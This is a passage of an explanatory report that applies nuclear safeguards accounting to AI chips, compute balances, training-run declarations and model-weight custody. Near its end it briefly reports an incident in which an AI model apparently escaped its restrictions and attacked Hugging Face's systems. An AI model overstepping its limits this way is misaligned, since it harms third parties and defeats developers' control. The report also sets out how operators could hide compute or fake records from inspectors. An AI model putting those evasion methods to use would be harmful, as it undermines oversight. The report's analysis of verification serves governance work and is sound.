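| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | No provision |

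That makes ten facilities in five countries with very large nuclear industries. For comparison, the IAEA did fieldwork at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The British and French offers make more continuous demands on companies than the American one. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sends accounts and basic design information to the IAEA for every facility on offer, whether or not the IAEA has selected it, according to the regulator's page *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. This is close to what Australia wanted from the United States around 1970. Britain can still withdraw facilities or material for reasons of national security.

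France made its offer through a three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the French government points out that Euratom inspects all French facilities with civilian nuclear material. International inspectors therefore visit a French fuel company's plant even if the IAEA never selects it.

Russia and China have offered less. Their versions of the Additional Protocol require information but do not let the IAEA visit to check it. Each year the IAEA concludes only that material in the few selected facilities of all five states stayed in peaceful use or left as the agreements allow.

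### How equal the burden has been

The American offer can seem symbolic. The government decides which plants go on the list and can remove them. It can also move safeguarded uranium into a weapons programme by sending a notice, and the IAEA inspects almost nothing.

The objection about withdrawal is correct but matters little, because the United States keeps its nuclear weapons, and material for more, outside safeguards. A promise never to withdraw uranium at a South Carolina fuel plant from safeguards would not affect that arsenal, so other countries would learn very little from it about American military power. Nobody in 1967 claimed that the offer would restrain the United States. Japan and the Europeans had asked for their competitors to carry the same burden, and the agreement's text fits that request.

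The small number of inspections is harder to excuse, because Australia's compromise called for full inspection of plants that were advanced or commercially sensitive. In the 1980s the IAEA largely kept to it by rotating inspections through the American fuel industry, and a Japanese manufacturer could then see that its American rivals were being inspected too. Still, fewer inspections were partly what the other states wanted, since they had proposed selective inspection to save money. Inspecting a plant in Virginia also takes up time that IAEA inspectors could use in a country where a diversion would break the treaty.

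Since 2005 the United States has had much less evidence to offer that its nuclear industry is treated like those abroad. The three American fuel factories that report to the IAEA only send figures, while similar factories in Japan and Germany also admit inspectors. The imbalance that President Johnson promised to remove has mostly returned. This has caused little protest, probably because the industries abroad have had decades to get used to inspectors, and because the fears of 1967 about stolen secrets and stopped production lines turned out to be exaggerated.

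Urenco's plant in New Mexico is the clearest example. It uses gas centrifuges and sells enriched uranium in an international market, so it meets both of Australia's criteria. IAEA inspectors can ask to enter the cascade halls at Urenco's plant in Almelo, in the Netherlands, at two hours' notice, but in New Mexico the company only has to report. The IAEA could select the New Mexico plant for inspection, and Urenco would have no right to refuse. The American government could prevent an inspection only by taking the plant off the list.

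## Applying nuclear accounting to AI chips and data centres

No international body keeps accounts of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so, some taken directly from the IAEA. A full system would need one account of the chips and another of what companies do with them, because the danger comes from the calculations the chips perform. The nuclear system needs only one kind of account because the material itself is dangerous.

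What inspectors need to check depends on the rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors can verify a cap on how much compute someone may own using only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared chips, without knowing what the chips are calculating. A rule about which models a company may train is harder to verify, because a properly declared chip can do forbidden work without moving.

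### Counting the chips

A chip can be accounted for as an item, like a reactor fuel assembly, because it arrives whole, can carry a unique number, and is either in its rack or not. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies track every advanced AI chip in a registry, from factory to destruction. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. At a minimum, the registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

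The procedure could follow nuclear practice closely, with the data centre as the balance area. Suppose a data centre receives 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each. The supplier reports the shipment, the data centre reports the receipt, and the state authority compares the two lists of serial numbers. If staff move a server to another rack in the same building, the account does not change. If a chip fails, staff report that they have destroyed it or sent it back.

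As with fuel assemblies, the books and the yearly count should agree exactly. If the books show 100,000 chips and the staff find 99,992, a whole eight-chip server may be missing.

Inspectors would not have to check every server, but they would have to decide how large a loss matters. No treaty defines a significant quantity of chips. A US export rule of November 2026 offers a possible starting point, because it applies above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations (single calculations, such as additions) a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips, or about 94 servers.

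The IAEA's formula for testing fuel assemblies then gives the size of the sample. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 94 of them are missing, inspectors would have to check

12,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/94)) = 393 servers, after rounding up

They would have to check 11,875 servers to be equally sure of noticing a single missing one. A random audit therefore needs far fewer checks to detect a large diversion than a small one. Belfield accepts this because training a leading model takes so many chips that random checks would probably catch anyone diverting enough to do it.

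Inspectors also need to know that the chips are real. A company that has sold some of its chips could leave dummies in the racks, or program its computers to report serial numbers that are no longer there. Opening some of the servers would expose a crude dummy. Belfield also describes a remote test in which an auditor sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. If someone has moved the chip from Europe to China, about 8,000 km away, a message from Europe and the reply take at least 50 milliseconds longer, because no signal travels faster than light. (Belfield's figure of a few microseconds is much too low, since light covers only about 300 metres in one.)

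Seals would be less useful on servers than in a nuclear store. An intact seal shows that the chips are still inside, but anyone with network access can run a different job on them. Staff would also have to break the seal whenever a part failed.

### Hardware inventory reports

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant. Its equivalent would be a "Hardware Inventory Report", which a developer or data centre operator would send confidentially to a central authority. The report would list AI chips, ordinary processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems.

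The longer list would help inspectors notice omissions. If a site declares 100,000 chips but has cooling and network equipment for 150,000, inspectors would have reason to ask the operator about the difference, although the site may only be planning to expand.

Krawec rates the feasibility of these reports as low because they depend on an international authority with the power to demand them, but gives a high rating to a public database of news and company announcements about AI, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. The low rating is not due to any difficulty in making the list, since a company needs to know what is in its data centre to repair and value it. A national authority with the necessary legal power could therefore start collecting reports much sooner.

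The first inventory would be the hardest, because companies already hold millions of chips that no registry has tracked. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data centre processors in 2023. They think inspectors might be able to find out where many older chips are and who owns them. Until they did, a company could explain an unregistered chip by saying it predated the registry.

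### A balance for computing time

Even with a perfect inventory of chips, inspectors can tell only that a data centre could have trained a forbidden model. To find out whether it did, they need to account for how the chips were used. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much computing the chips at a known site have done and check that declared work makes up nearly all of it.

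Computing time differs from uranium in that nobody can store it. If the IAEA doubts the weight of a cylinder, it can weigh the cylinder again next week. An hour of a chip's time leaves no stock behind to measure, so the balance has no opening or closing inventory:

unaccounted time = available time − declared work − idle time

In this invented example, a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and closes its balance after 30 days, or 720 hours.

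| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72 million |
| Training one large model | 36 million |
| Answering users' requests | 25 million |
| Smaller jobs | 4 million |
| Idle or under repair | 5 million |
| Unaccounted for | 2 million |

Suppose the standard error of the balance is 2 per cent of the available time, or 1.44 million chip-hours. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, as in the fuel plant example, the alarm limit is about 2.4 million chip-hours. The missing 2 million would not trigger an alarm. A hidden job would have to use about 4.7 million chip-hours, or 3.3 standard errors, for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

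In operations, the data centre's capacity over the 30 days is

100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.6 × 10^26

and the amount that the balance could miss is

3.3 × 0.02 × 2.6 × 10^26 = 1.7 × 10^25

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. On these assumptions, a company could train such a model in a month without its balance reliably showing it.

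The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes the hidden job uses the chips at their full theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves around 50 per cent of that speed. At that rate, the hidden job would need about 35 days to pass the EU threshold. But size makes detection harder, as it does at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. To detect a hidden job of 10^25 operations in a month, inspectors would need a standard error of about 1.2 per cent at a data centre with 100,000 chips, and about 0.12 per cent at one with a million.

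As with plutonium, more frequent balances would mainly help detect sudden misuse. With weekly balances and the same 2 per cent error, inspectors could reliably detect a hidden job of about 4 × 10^24 operations in a week. An operator who spread 10^25 operations evenly over the 30 days would stay below that threshold, using 2.3 × 10^24 a week.

Nobody has shown that inspectors could achieve an error of 2 per cent. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip can reach anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its theoretical speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. Meta found that the speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, even within a single training run.

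### Three ways to estimate use from outside

Baker and colleagues would place measuring devices outside the chips, so that inspectors could add them to existing data centres and would not have to trust the chips' manufacturer. The simplest quantity to measure is how many hours the chips are active. An electricity meter on the supply to each server could record this, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meter. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

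The harder part is to decide how many of those hours the declared work explains. Baker and colleagues set out three methods. In one, inspectors assume that the company did its declared work about as efficiently as anyone could:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × best achievable efficiency)

If the training run in the table took 5 × 10^25 operations, each chip can perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the best achievable efficiency is 50 per cent, then the run needed at least about 27.8 million chip-hours. The company says it took 36 million. It could have used the other 8.2 million to secretly train another model with nearly 1.5 × 10^25 operations, or its engineers may have written slow code.

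An honest company could therefore fail the test, and by a wider margin than the 2 per cent error in the illustration implies. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help the company reach the assumed efficiency. This would lower its electricity bill, but it would also pass on valuable know-how, perhaps to a rival country.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but the relationship depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Training programs often repeat calculations instead of storing the results, so a chip may perform many more operations than the finished model required. Inspectors would have to limit how much repetition a company could claim.

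An operator can hide work even when power readings are accurate. Suppose one server's readings are consistent with either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and a second server's with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator says that the first server did A and the second did B, and produces 100 units of each as proof. In fact the servers did the opposite, and the operator has another 100 undeclared units of each. Baker and colleagues would reject any claim that divides the work so inefficiently.

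Their remaining method compares patterns over time. Inspectors would run the declared job on similar chips, record how its power use or data traffic rises and falls, and accept only the company's chip-hours that match this pattern. This could expose a company that found a faster way to do its declared work and used the saved time for something else. The method might fail if the company could compress the declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern. Researchers don't yet know whether that is possible.

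All three methods become more precise with more sensors. A sensor for every chip would require making and installing millions of devices, while a sensor for every rack would be cheaper but leave a larger error. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurement is suitable when a small undeclared share of computing is tolerable. That share will become more dangerous if developers need less compute to train a given model.

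### Checking samples of recorded work

Inspectors cannot measure last month's computing again, but they can repeat some of it if the operator has kept records. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would log a random sample of the data passing between servers, or perhaps between individual chips. Inspectors could compare the logs with the declared jobs. They could also rerun random segments of a recorded job on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match.

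The balance makes it harder to leave work out of the records, and sampling complements it by making false entries harder to add. An operator who wants to hide 6.6 per cent of the available time, the amount the balance in the illustration could miss, may prefer to cover it with invented customer jobs so that nothing appears to be missing. If 6.6 per cent of a very large set of equally sized records are false, inspectors need to test only 44 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If 1 per cent are false, they need to test 299.

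The calculation optimistically assumes that inspectors always recognise a false record. Baker and colleagues say an operator might be able to fake results that pass a rerun, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. Honest results can also differ slightly from a rerun, because chips round numbers and may add them up in a different order each time.

The operator must also not know in advance which records inspectors will choose. One solution uses hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the record. The operator sends a hash of every record, and the inspectors pick some of the hashes without seeing the records' contents. The operator then keeps only the chosen records for later examination. However, if the inspectors choose while the work is still running, the operator could adjust the work to suit their choice.

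Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing the same data. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the records may include medical questions or classified documents, and some AI companies offer customers a service that keeps no data.

The logging devices have limits too. Any that could see all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. None of the logging devices would be useful for encrypted traffic unless the inspectors had the key.

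### Which company would be the operator

In the nuclear system, the operator is the company that runs the plant, regardless of who owns the uranium. The same principle would usually identify one company as responsible for the chips in a data centre, but that company may not know what the chips are being used for.

| Arrangement | Operator for the chip account | Who can report on use |
|---|---|---|
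| A company trains its own models in its own data centre | That company | The same company |
| A cloud company rents its chips to a developer | The cloud company | The cloud company for hours and power, the developer for the content of the job |
| A developer keeps its own chips in a rented building | The developer | The developer, with the landlord's electricity readings as a check |
| A cloud company rents chips to a reseller, which rents them to users | The cloud company | The cloud company for hours, the reseller for customers' names, the users for their jobs |

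When a cloud company and a developer report separately on the same job, the authority can compare their reports, like those from the sender and receiver of a uranium cylinder. For example, the developer might report 20 million chip-hours for a training run when the cloud company billed the developer for 28 million. If a company trains models in its own data centre, there is no second report to compare, so inspectors would need to rely more on their own sensors there.

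The accounting is most likely to fail at the reseller. A cloud company may honestly report that it rented 5,000 chips to a firm in Singapore without knowing that the firm has passed them on to someone else. Each firm in the chain would need a duty to identify its own customer in order to work like a nuclear operator.

If investigators find forbidden work, they also have to decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a duty to report violations could help. A cloud company is likely to notice misuse of its own chips sooner than an international inspector, so if it stays silent, it may be an accomplice. This inference is reasonable if the company can see signs of misuse, but unfair if it has promised its customers, for good reasons, not to look at their data.

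### Using chips from another country

Unlike uranium, an AI chip can be used from abroad without crossing a border. A company in Beijing can send data and instructions to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The registry would record no transfer, and an inspector in Malaysia would find every chip in its place.

American export controls had the same gap for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Commerce Department advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent access to one elsewhere.

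The department has now narrowed the gap through the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips covered by US controls needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give certain companies more computing power than the rule's threshold of 12,000,000 units. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China.

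If the data centre starts serving these customers after receiving the chips, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the licence. Data centres that already served them have 90 days from 19 November 2026, when the rule took effect, to obtain one if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

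Two features of the rule would be useful in an accounting system. It places duties on whoever controls the chips now, even if that company had no part in the original sale. It also counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources and work as a unified whole. Several buildings in different cities might therefore have to form a single balance area when accounting for use, although each would keep its own chip inventory.

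But the threshold limits computing power at any one time, not total computation. A customer with 740 chips of the kind in the illustration would be just below it. At half their theoretical speed, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is above the EU's threshold. A year is a long time in AI development, but a customer could finish sooner by renting similar numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres.

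The rule also relies on data centres to identify their customers and the customers' owners, rather than on measurements of what the chips do. A customer that hides its Chinese parent behind enough other companies may pass these checks. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how it combines sites to be key issues.

Under nuclear safeguards, Malaysia would be responsible for a plant on its territory, whereas under this rule the US government regulates a data centre in Malaysia because of where the technology in its chips came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. Host governments could therefore face consequences for what private companies do, much as a state does under a safeguards agreement, but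 without having agreed to any rules.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is now a more serious concern than in 2024, when Belfield wrote that most assessments considered it relatively small and insignificant. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

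A registry would make smuggling riskier. Suppose a trading company in Singapore buys 2,000 chips and secretly sends them to China. It could truthfully report receiving the chips but not report sending them on. The next inventory would show that they were missing, and under Belfield's proposal the trading company would be responsible as the last recorded holder. Sellers would have a reason to check their buyers, because a seller that failed to record a sale would remain responsible for the chips.

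This works well against an established company with assets and a reputation, but badly against a shell company that closes before the inventory. Like Euratom's check on the yellowcake lost in 1968, the inventory would show that the chips were missing but not where they had gone, and a year is plenty of time to move 2,000 chips. For buyers without a track record, the authority could require an inspection soon after delivery instead of waiting for the yearly count.

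Remote location checks could shorten the delay further, since the authority would notice within days if a chip stopped responding or responded too slowly. But chips also stop responding when they fail or when staff switch them off, so the authority would have to follow up many harmless cases. A smuggler could also report stolen chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the remains of at least some of the chips that companies said they had scrapped.

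### Data centres that nobody has declared

Every balance described so far covers a known data centre. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, a division based partly on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Iraq's secret enrichment programme did not show up in the accounts of its declared fuel. Similarly, a company or government could keep perfect accounts at ten data centres and train a forbidden model at an eleventh.

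The best accounting check against this is a balance for the whole supply of chips. Inspectors would start with the number of chips that factories had made, subtract the number that companies had destroyed, and compare the result with the number at declared sites. Chip production is unusually suitable for such a balance. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while every type of nuclear equipment that the main export control group covers has at least six manufacturers.

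Even a small gap in such a balance could matter. If factories made 4 million chips in a year and inspectors could not find 0.5 per cent of them, 20,000 chips would be missing. At the speed in the illustration and 50 per cent efficiency, a hidden data centre with that many chips could perform 10^25 operations in less than 12 days. The missing chips might instead be spread among hundreds of small owners, particularly if the registry exempted such owners, as Baker and colleagues suggest it could.

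The balance would also cover only participating factories. Belfield's proposal relies on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so it would not count chips that China designed and made for itself.

Inspectors would need evidence from outside the accounts to find the site. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, national intelligence, and reports from people who build, supply or guard data centres. They consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple to set up, but their effectiveness is uncertain because a government might let only a small group of loyal staff know about the site.

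## Applying nuclear accounting to AI models and training runs

Inspectors can use chip counts and compute balances to work out what a company could have trained, but the danger comes from the finished model. Its weights are computer files, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A ledger of who holds the weights, like those kept for plutonium, cannot reveal their theft, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place.

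### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Suppose a company keeps one copy of a model and closes its books once a year, as the fuel plant does. It started the year with one copy, received and shipped none, and still has one, so the unaccounted-for amount is zero. The amount would still be zero if an employee had copied the files to a portable drive in June. Staff at the fuel plant can notice a stolen drum because it is gone, but someone who steals weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so counting more often or more carefully does not help.

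Copying a model is also quick. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) accepts that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer graphics chips.

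Inspectors could use a hash of the model's files to recognise an exact copy if they found one. But a thief could change the hash by altering a single weight, which would barely affect the model.

Stolen model weights are also harder to recover fully than nuclear material. When the fuel company at Lingen got its three boxes of uranium back untouched, nobody else had the material, but a developer that gets stolen weights back cannot know whether the thief kept a copy. If someone has published the weights, a court can order a website to remove them, but it cannot reach everyone who has already downloaded them. The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on the assumption that turning plutonium into weapon components takes weeks, but a thief with suitable chips could run a stolen model the same day.

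### A threshold that has to keep falling

Many proposals therefore focus on training runs, which need a lot of chips and time, and set a threshold for the runs that matter. That threshold is the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity. The 8 kg figure for plutonium has stayed useful because the physics of a bomb does not change. AI thresholds are usually set as a number of computing operations, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time.

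Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

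e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models of the same capability. The table also includes an earlier estimate of threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites, and two other figures from Ho and colleagues: ninefold, which they got by looking only at the most efficiently trained models, and fiftyfold, the top of their range.

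| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a forbidden training run soon becomes small enough to hide. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 25,700 of the chips in the earlier illustration, running at half their theoretical speed. Reaching the same capability in 90 days would take about 4,300 chips a year later and about 710 after two years, fewer than the 750 at which the US export rule of November 2026 starts to apply. The threshold after one year would be 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and a monthly compute balance for a data centre with 100,000 chips could fail to detect that much computation.

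The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range extends down to no improvement, mainly because estimates of k differ between the Llama families. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally for small and large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. If so, the threshold would need to fall more slowly once it reached small runs. After two years, the threefold and ninefold estimates give thresholds that differ by a factor of nine, so a regulator could not simply write a formula into a treaty.

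Recent evidence suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

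*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26, and that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov's point is fair, but the same efficiency gains will also reduce the compute those capabilities need.

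OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would not go out of date when companies learned to train with less compute. But pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

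A wrong threshold would also do more harm in AI than in the nuclear system. The IAEA uses the significant quantity to decide how large a loss it should be able to detect, but a fuel plant records its uranium in grams regardless. Most AI proposals use the threshold to decide who has to report, so a developer just below it would leave no records to check.

### Declaring a training run

The simplest record is a declaration. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what one could contain: the data and code, the main settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and hashes of the training logs and the finished model. The developer signs the record, and the model's hash ties it to one exact file, so an inspector could tell if the company later released a different file under the same name.

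In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, including small experiments, with its chip-hours, user, model and data, and then publish how much of their compute went to making models more capable. They consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter audits could keep the error at about 6 per cent, which is equivalent to 60,000 chips for a company with a million.

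An inspector could check a declaration against the compute balance and the cloud company's bills. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors also interview a developer's staff, audit its documents and perhaps review its code. These checks could expose a run that used twice the declared compute.

Accounting records are less useful for establishing what a training run was for. An experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable, and the company decides how to label it. A developer could also split one large run into several smaller ones, each below the threshold, and describe them as unrelated. Only its staff would know that the runs were stages in training one model, unless an inspector noticed that each run started from the weights the previous one produced.

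Even an evaluator with good access may not be able to share what it learns. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An international inspector would probably face both problems and have less goodwill from the company.

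### Recomputing part of a run

Inspectors can trust a declaration more if they can repeat some of the work. Shavit brought this idea to the verification of AI agreements in 2023. He adapted Proof-of-Learning, a technique that lets a developer show that it really did the training behind a model. His scheme works in four steps:

1. The built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
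2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a matching transcript for every snapshot they find.
4. The two sides check, without exposing the developer's secrets, that training according to the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

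A hidden run would leave snapshots that matched no permitted transcript. If 5,000 of a company's 100,000 chips had been used in the run and each had saved a snapshot, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. Shavit acknowledged that companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needs.

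Later researchers changed the scheme. Baker and colleagues put logging devices outside the chips, in case a supplier has tampered with the built-in features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that puts an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to record the training.

Other proposals focused on the transcript. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. At the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data), it publishes a single hash that commits it to all these records. Segments are then chosen at random for the verifier to repeat, and the developer can delete the records of the others. But large language models are trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would have to publish hashes much more often than once per epoch.

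*OVIG* (2026) adds the rule that each segment of a training run must start from the saved state where the previous segment ended, so a developer cannot assemble a false history from segments of unrelated runs.

Dividing a training run into short segments makes the check practical. Repeating a whole run of 10^26 operations on 1,000 of the illustrative chips, at half speed, would take more than six years. If the developer divides the run into 100,000 segments and falsifies 5 per cent of them, inspectors need to repeat only 60 segments for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, which would take the same chips about 33 hours. If the developer falsified only 0.1 per cent, perhaps to hide some forbidden training data, inspectors would have to repeat almost 3,000 segments for the same chance, which would take more than two months.

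The small differences between an honest result and its rerun matter more here because they can accumulate over a long run, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference. *SciCheck* sensibly measures it relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, but a dishonest developer could try to hide small changes within any tolerance.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce repetition by combining occasional repeats with quick "fingerprints" of how the model behaves during training. Their method can also show whether the developer used a particular piece of data. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models.

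If recomputation works, an inspector can confirm that the recorded data and code produced the recorded weights. The developer may still have done another run without recording it, which only the compute balance or a search for hidden data centres could reveal. It may also have designed the data or code to mislead a partial check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

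### Testing the finished model

Inspectors can avoid some of these difficulties by testing what the model can do. For example, a developer could declare that its model failed a test of whether it can help design a biological weapon, and an inspector with access to the model could repeat the test.

The inspector needs to know that the model under test is the declared one, but the developer may not want to hand over the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses both concerns with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developer first commits to a fixed version of the model. The inspector then chooses the evaluation, and the developer proves that the committed version produced the result. Because the developer commits before it knows the evaluation, it cannot substitute a model prepared for that test.

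Such a proof establishes the score but not how hard anyone tried to raise it. A model that fails a test may pass after more training or with better instructions, so a low score shows only what the model did under the conditions of the test. The company knows what its engineers achieved with the model in private. It also knows of versions it has not submitted, perhaps including one without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

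### Keeping track of the weights

A custody log would record the location and hash of every authorised copy of a model, who can open it, and when someone last moved it. The log resembles a fuel plant's ledger, but inspectors would have to use it differently. They could visit each listed server, check that the file matches its hash, and compare the log with the server's access records. These checks cannot prove that the log lists every copy, and the company may not know either, because a careful thief would not leave an entry.

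The log is therefore more useful when combined with physical and technical barriers, like the seals and cameras at a plutonium store. A company could keep the weights on a few servers and limit how fast data can leave them. At 100 megabits per second, copying the 2-terabyte model would take almost two days instead of half an hour, which gives staff time to notice. Inspectors could test whether the limit works, and unlike a yearly count, this test does not require anything to be missing.

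A custody log also has to cover copies of the weights held by other companies. If a developer rents chips in five countries to serve its customers, copies may be in all five, and each cloud company would need to confirm its own entries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the log for that model no longer has a purpose.

### Reporting theft and loss of control

States send the IAEA special reports about lost nuclear material. An AI version would have to be triggered by evidence of an incident, such as an unauthorized login to a server that holds model weights or an unexplained transfer of 2 terabytes. A threshold based on the amount lost would not work, because anyone who obtains one copy of the weights has the whole model.

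If a company reported a suspected theft, an inspector could examine the login records and check whether the company had closed the security gap. If the company reported nothing, the inspector would usually have no shortage to investigate. Companies also have reasons to wait, since admitting a theft could alarm customers and investors, and early evidence is often ambiguous. A workable rule would require companies to report a theft when they reasonably suspect one, and would protect those whose suspicion turned out to be wrong.

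In a loss of control, a model acts against its developer's intentions and escapes its restrictions. This has no nuclear equivalent, because uranium does not act by itself. A loss of control can leave evidence outside the company. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes an "accidental cyberattack from OpenAI" on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim's report can serve as a second record, like the receiver's report on a cylinder of uranium. If a model escaped its restrictions but stayed on the developer's network, only the developer might know.

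The incident led to proposals for new laws. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the incident as an example of a model that had "gone rogue", according to *AI #179 Part 2*. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, IT之家 reports. A duty to report incidents should therefore not depend on how much compute a model used, since a small model can also break into another company's computers.

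### What developers report voluntarily

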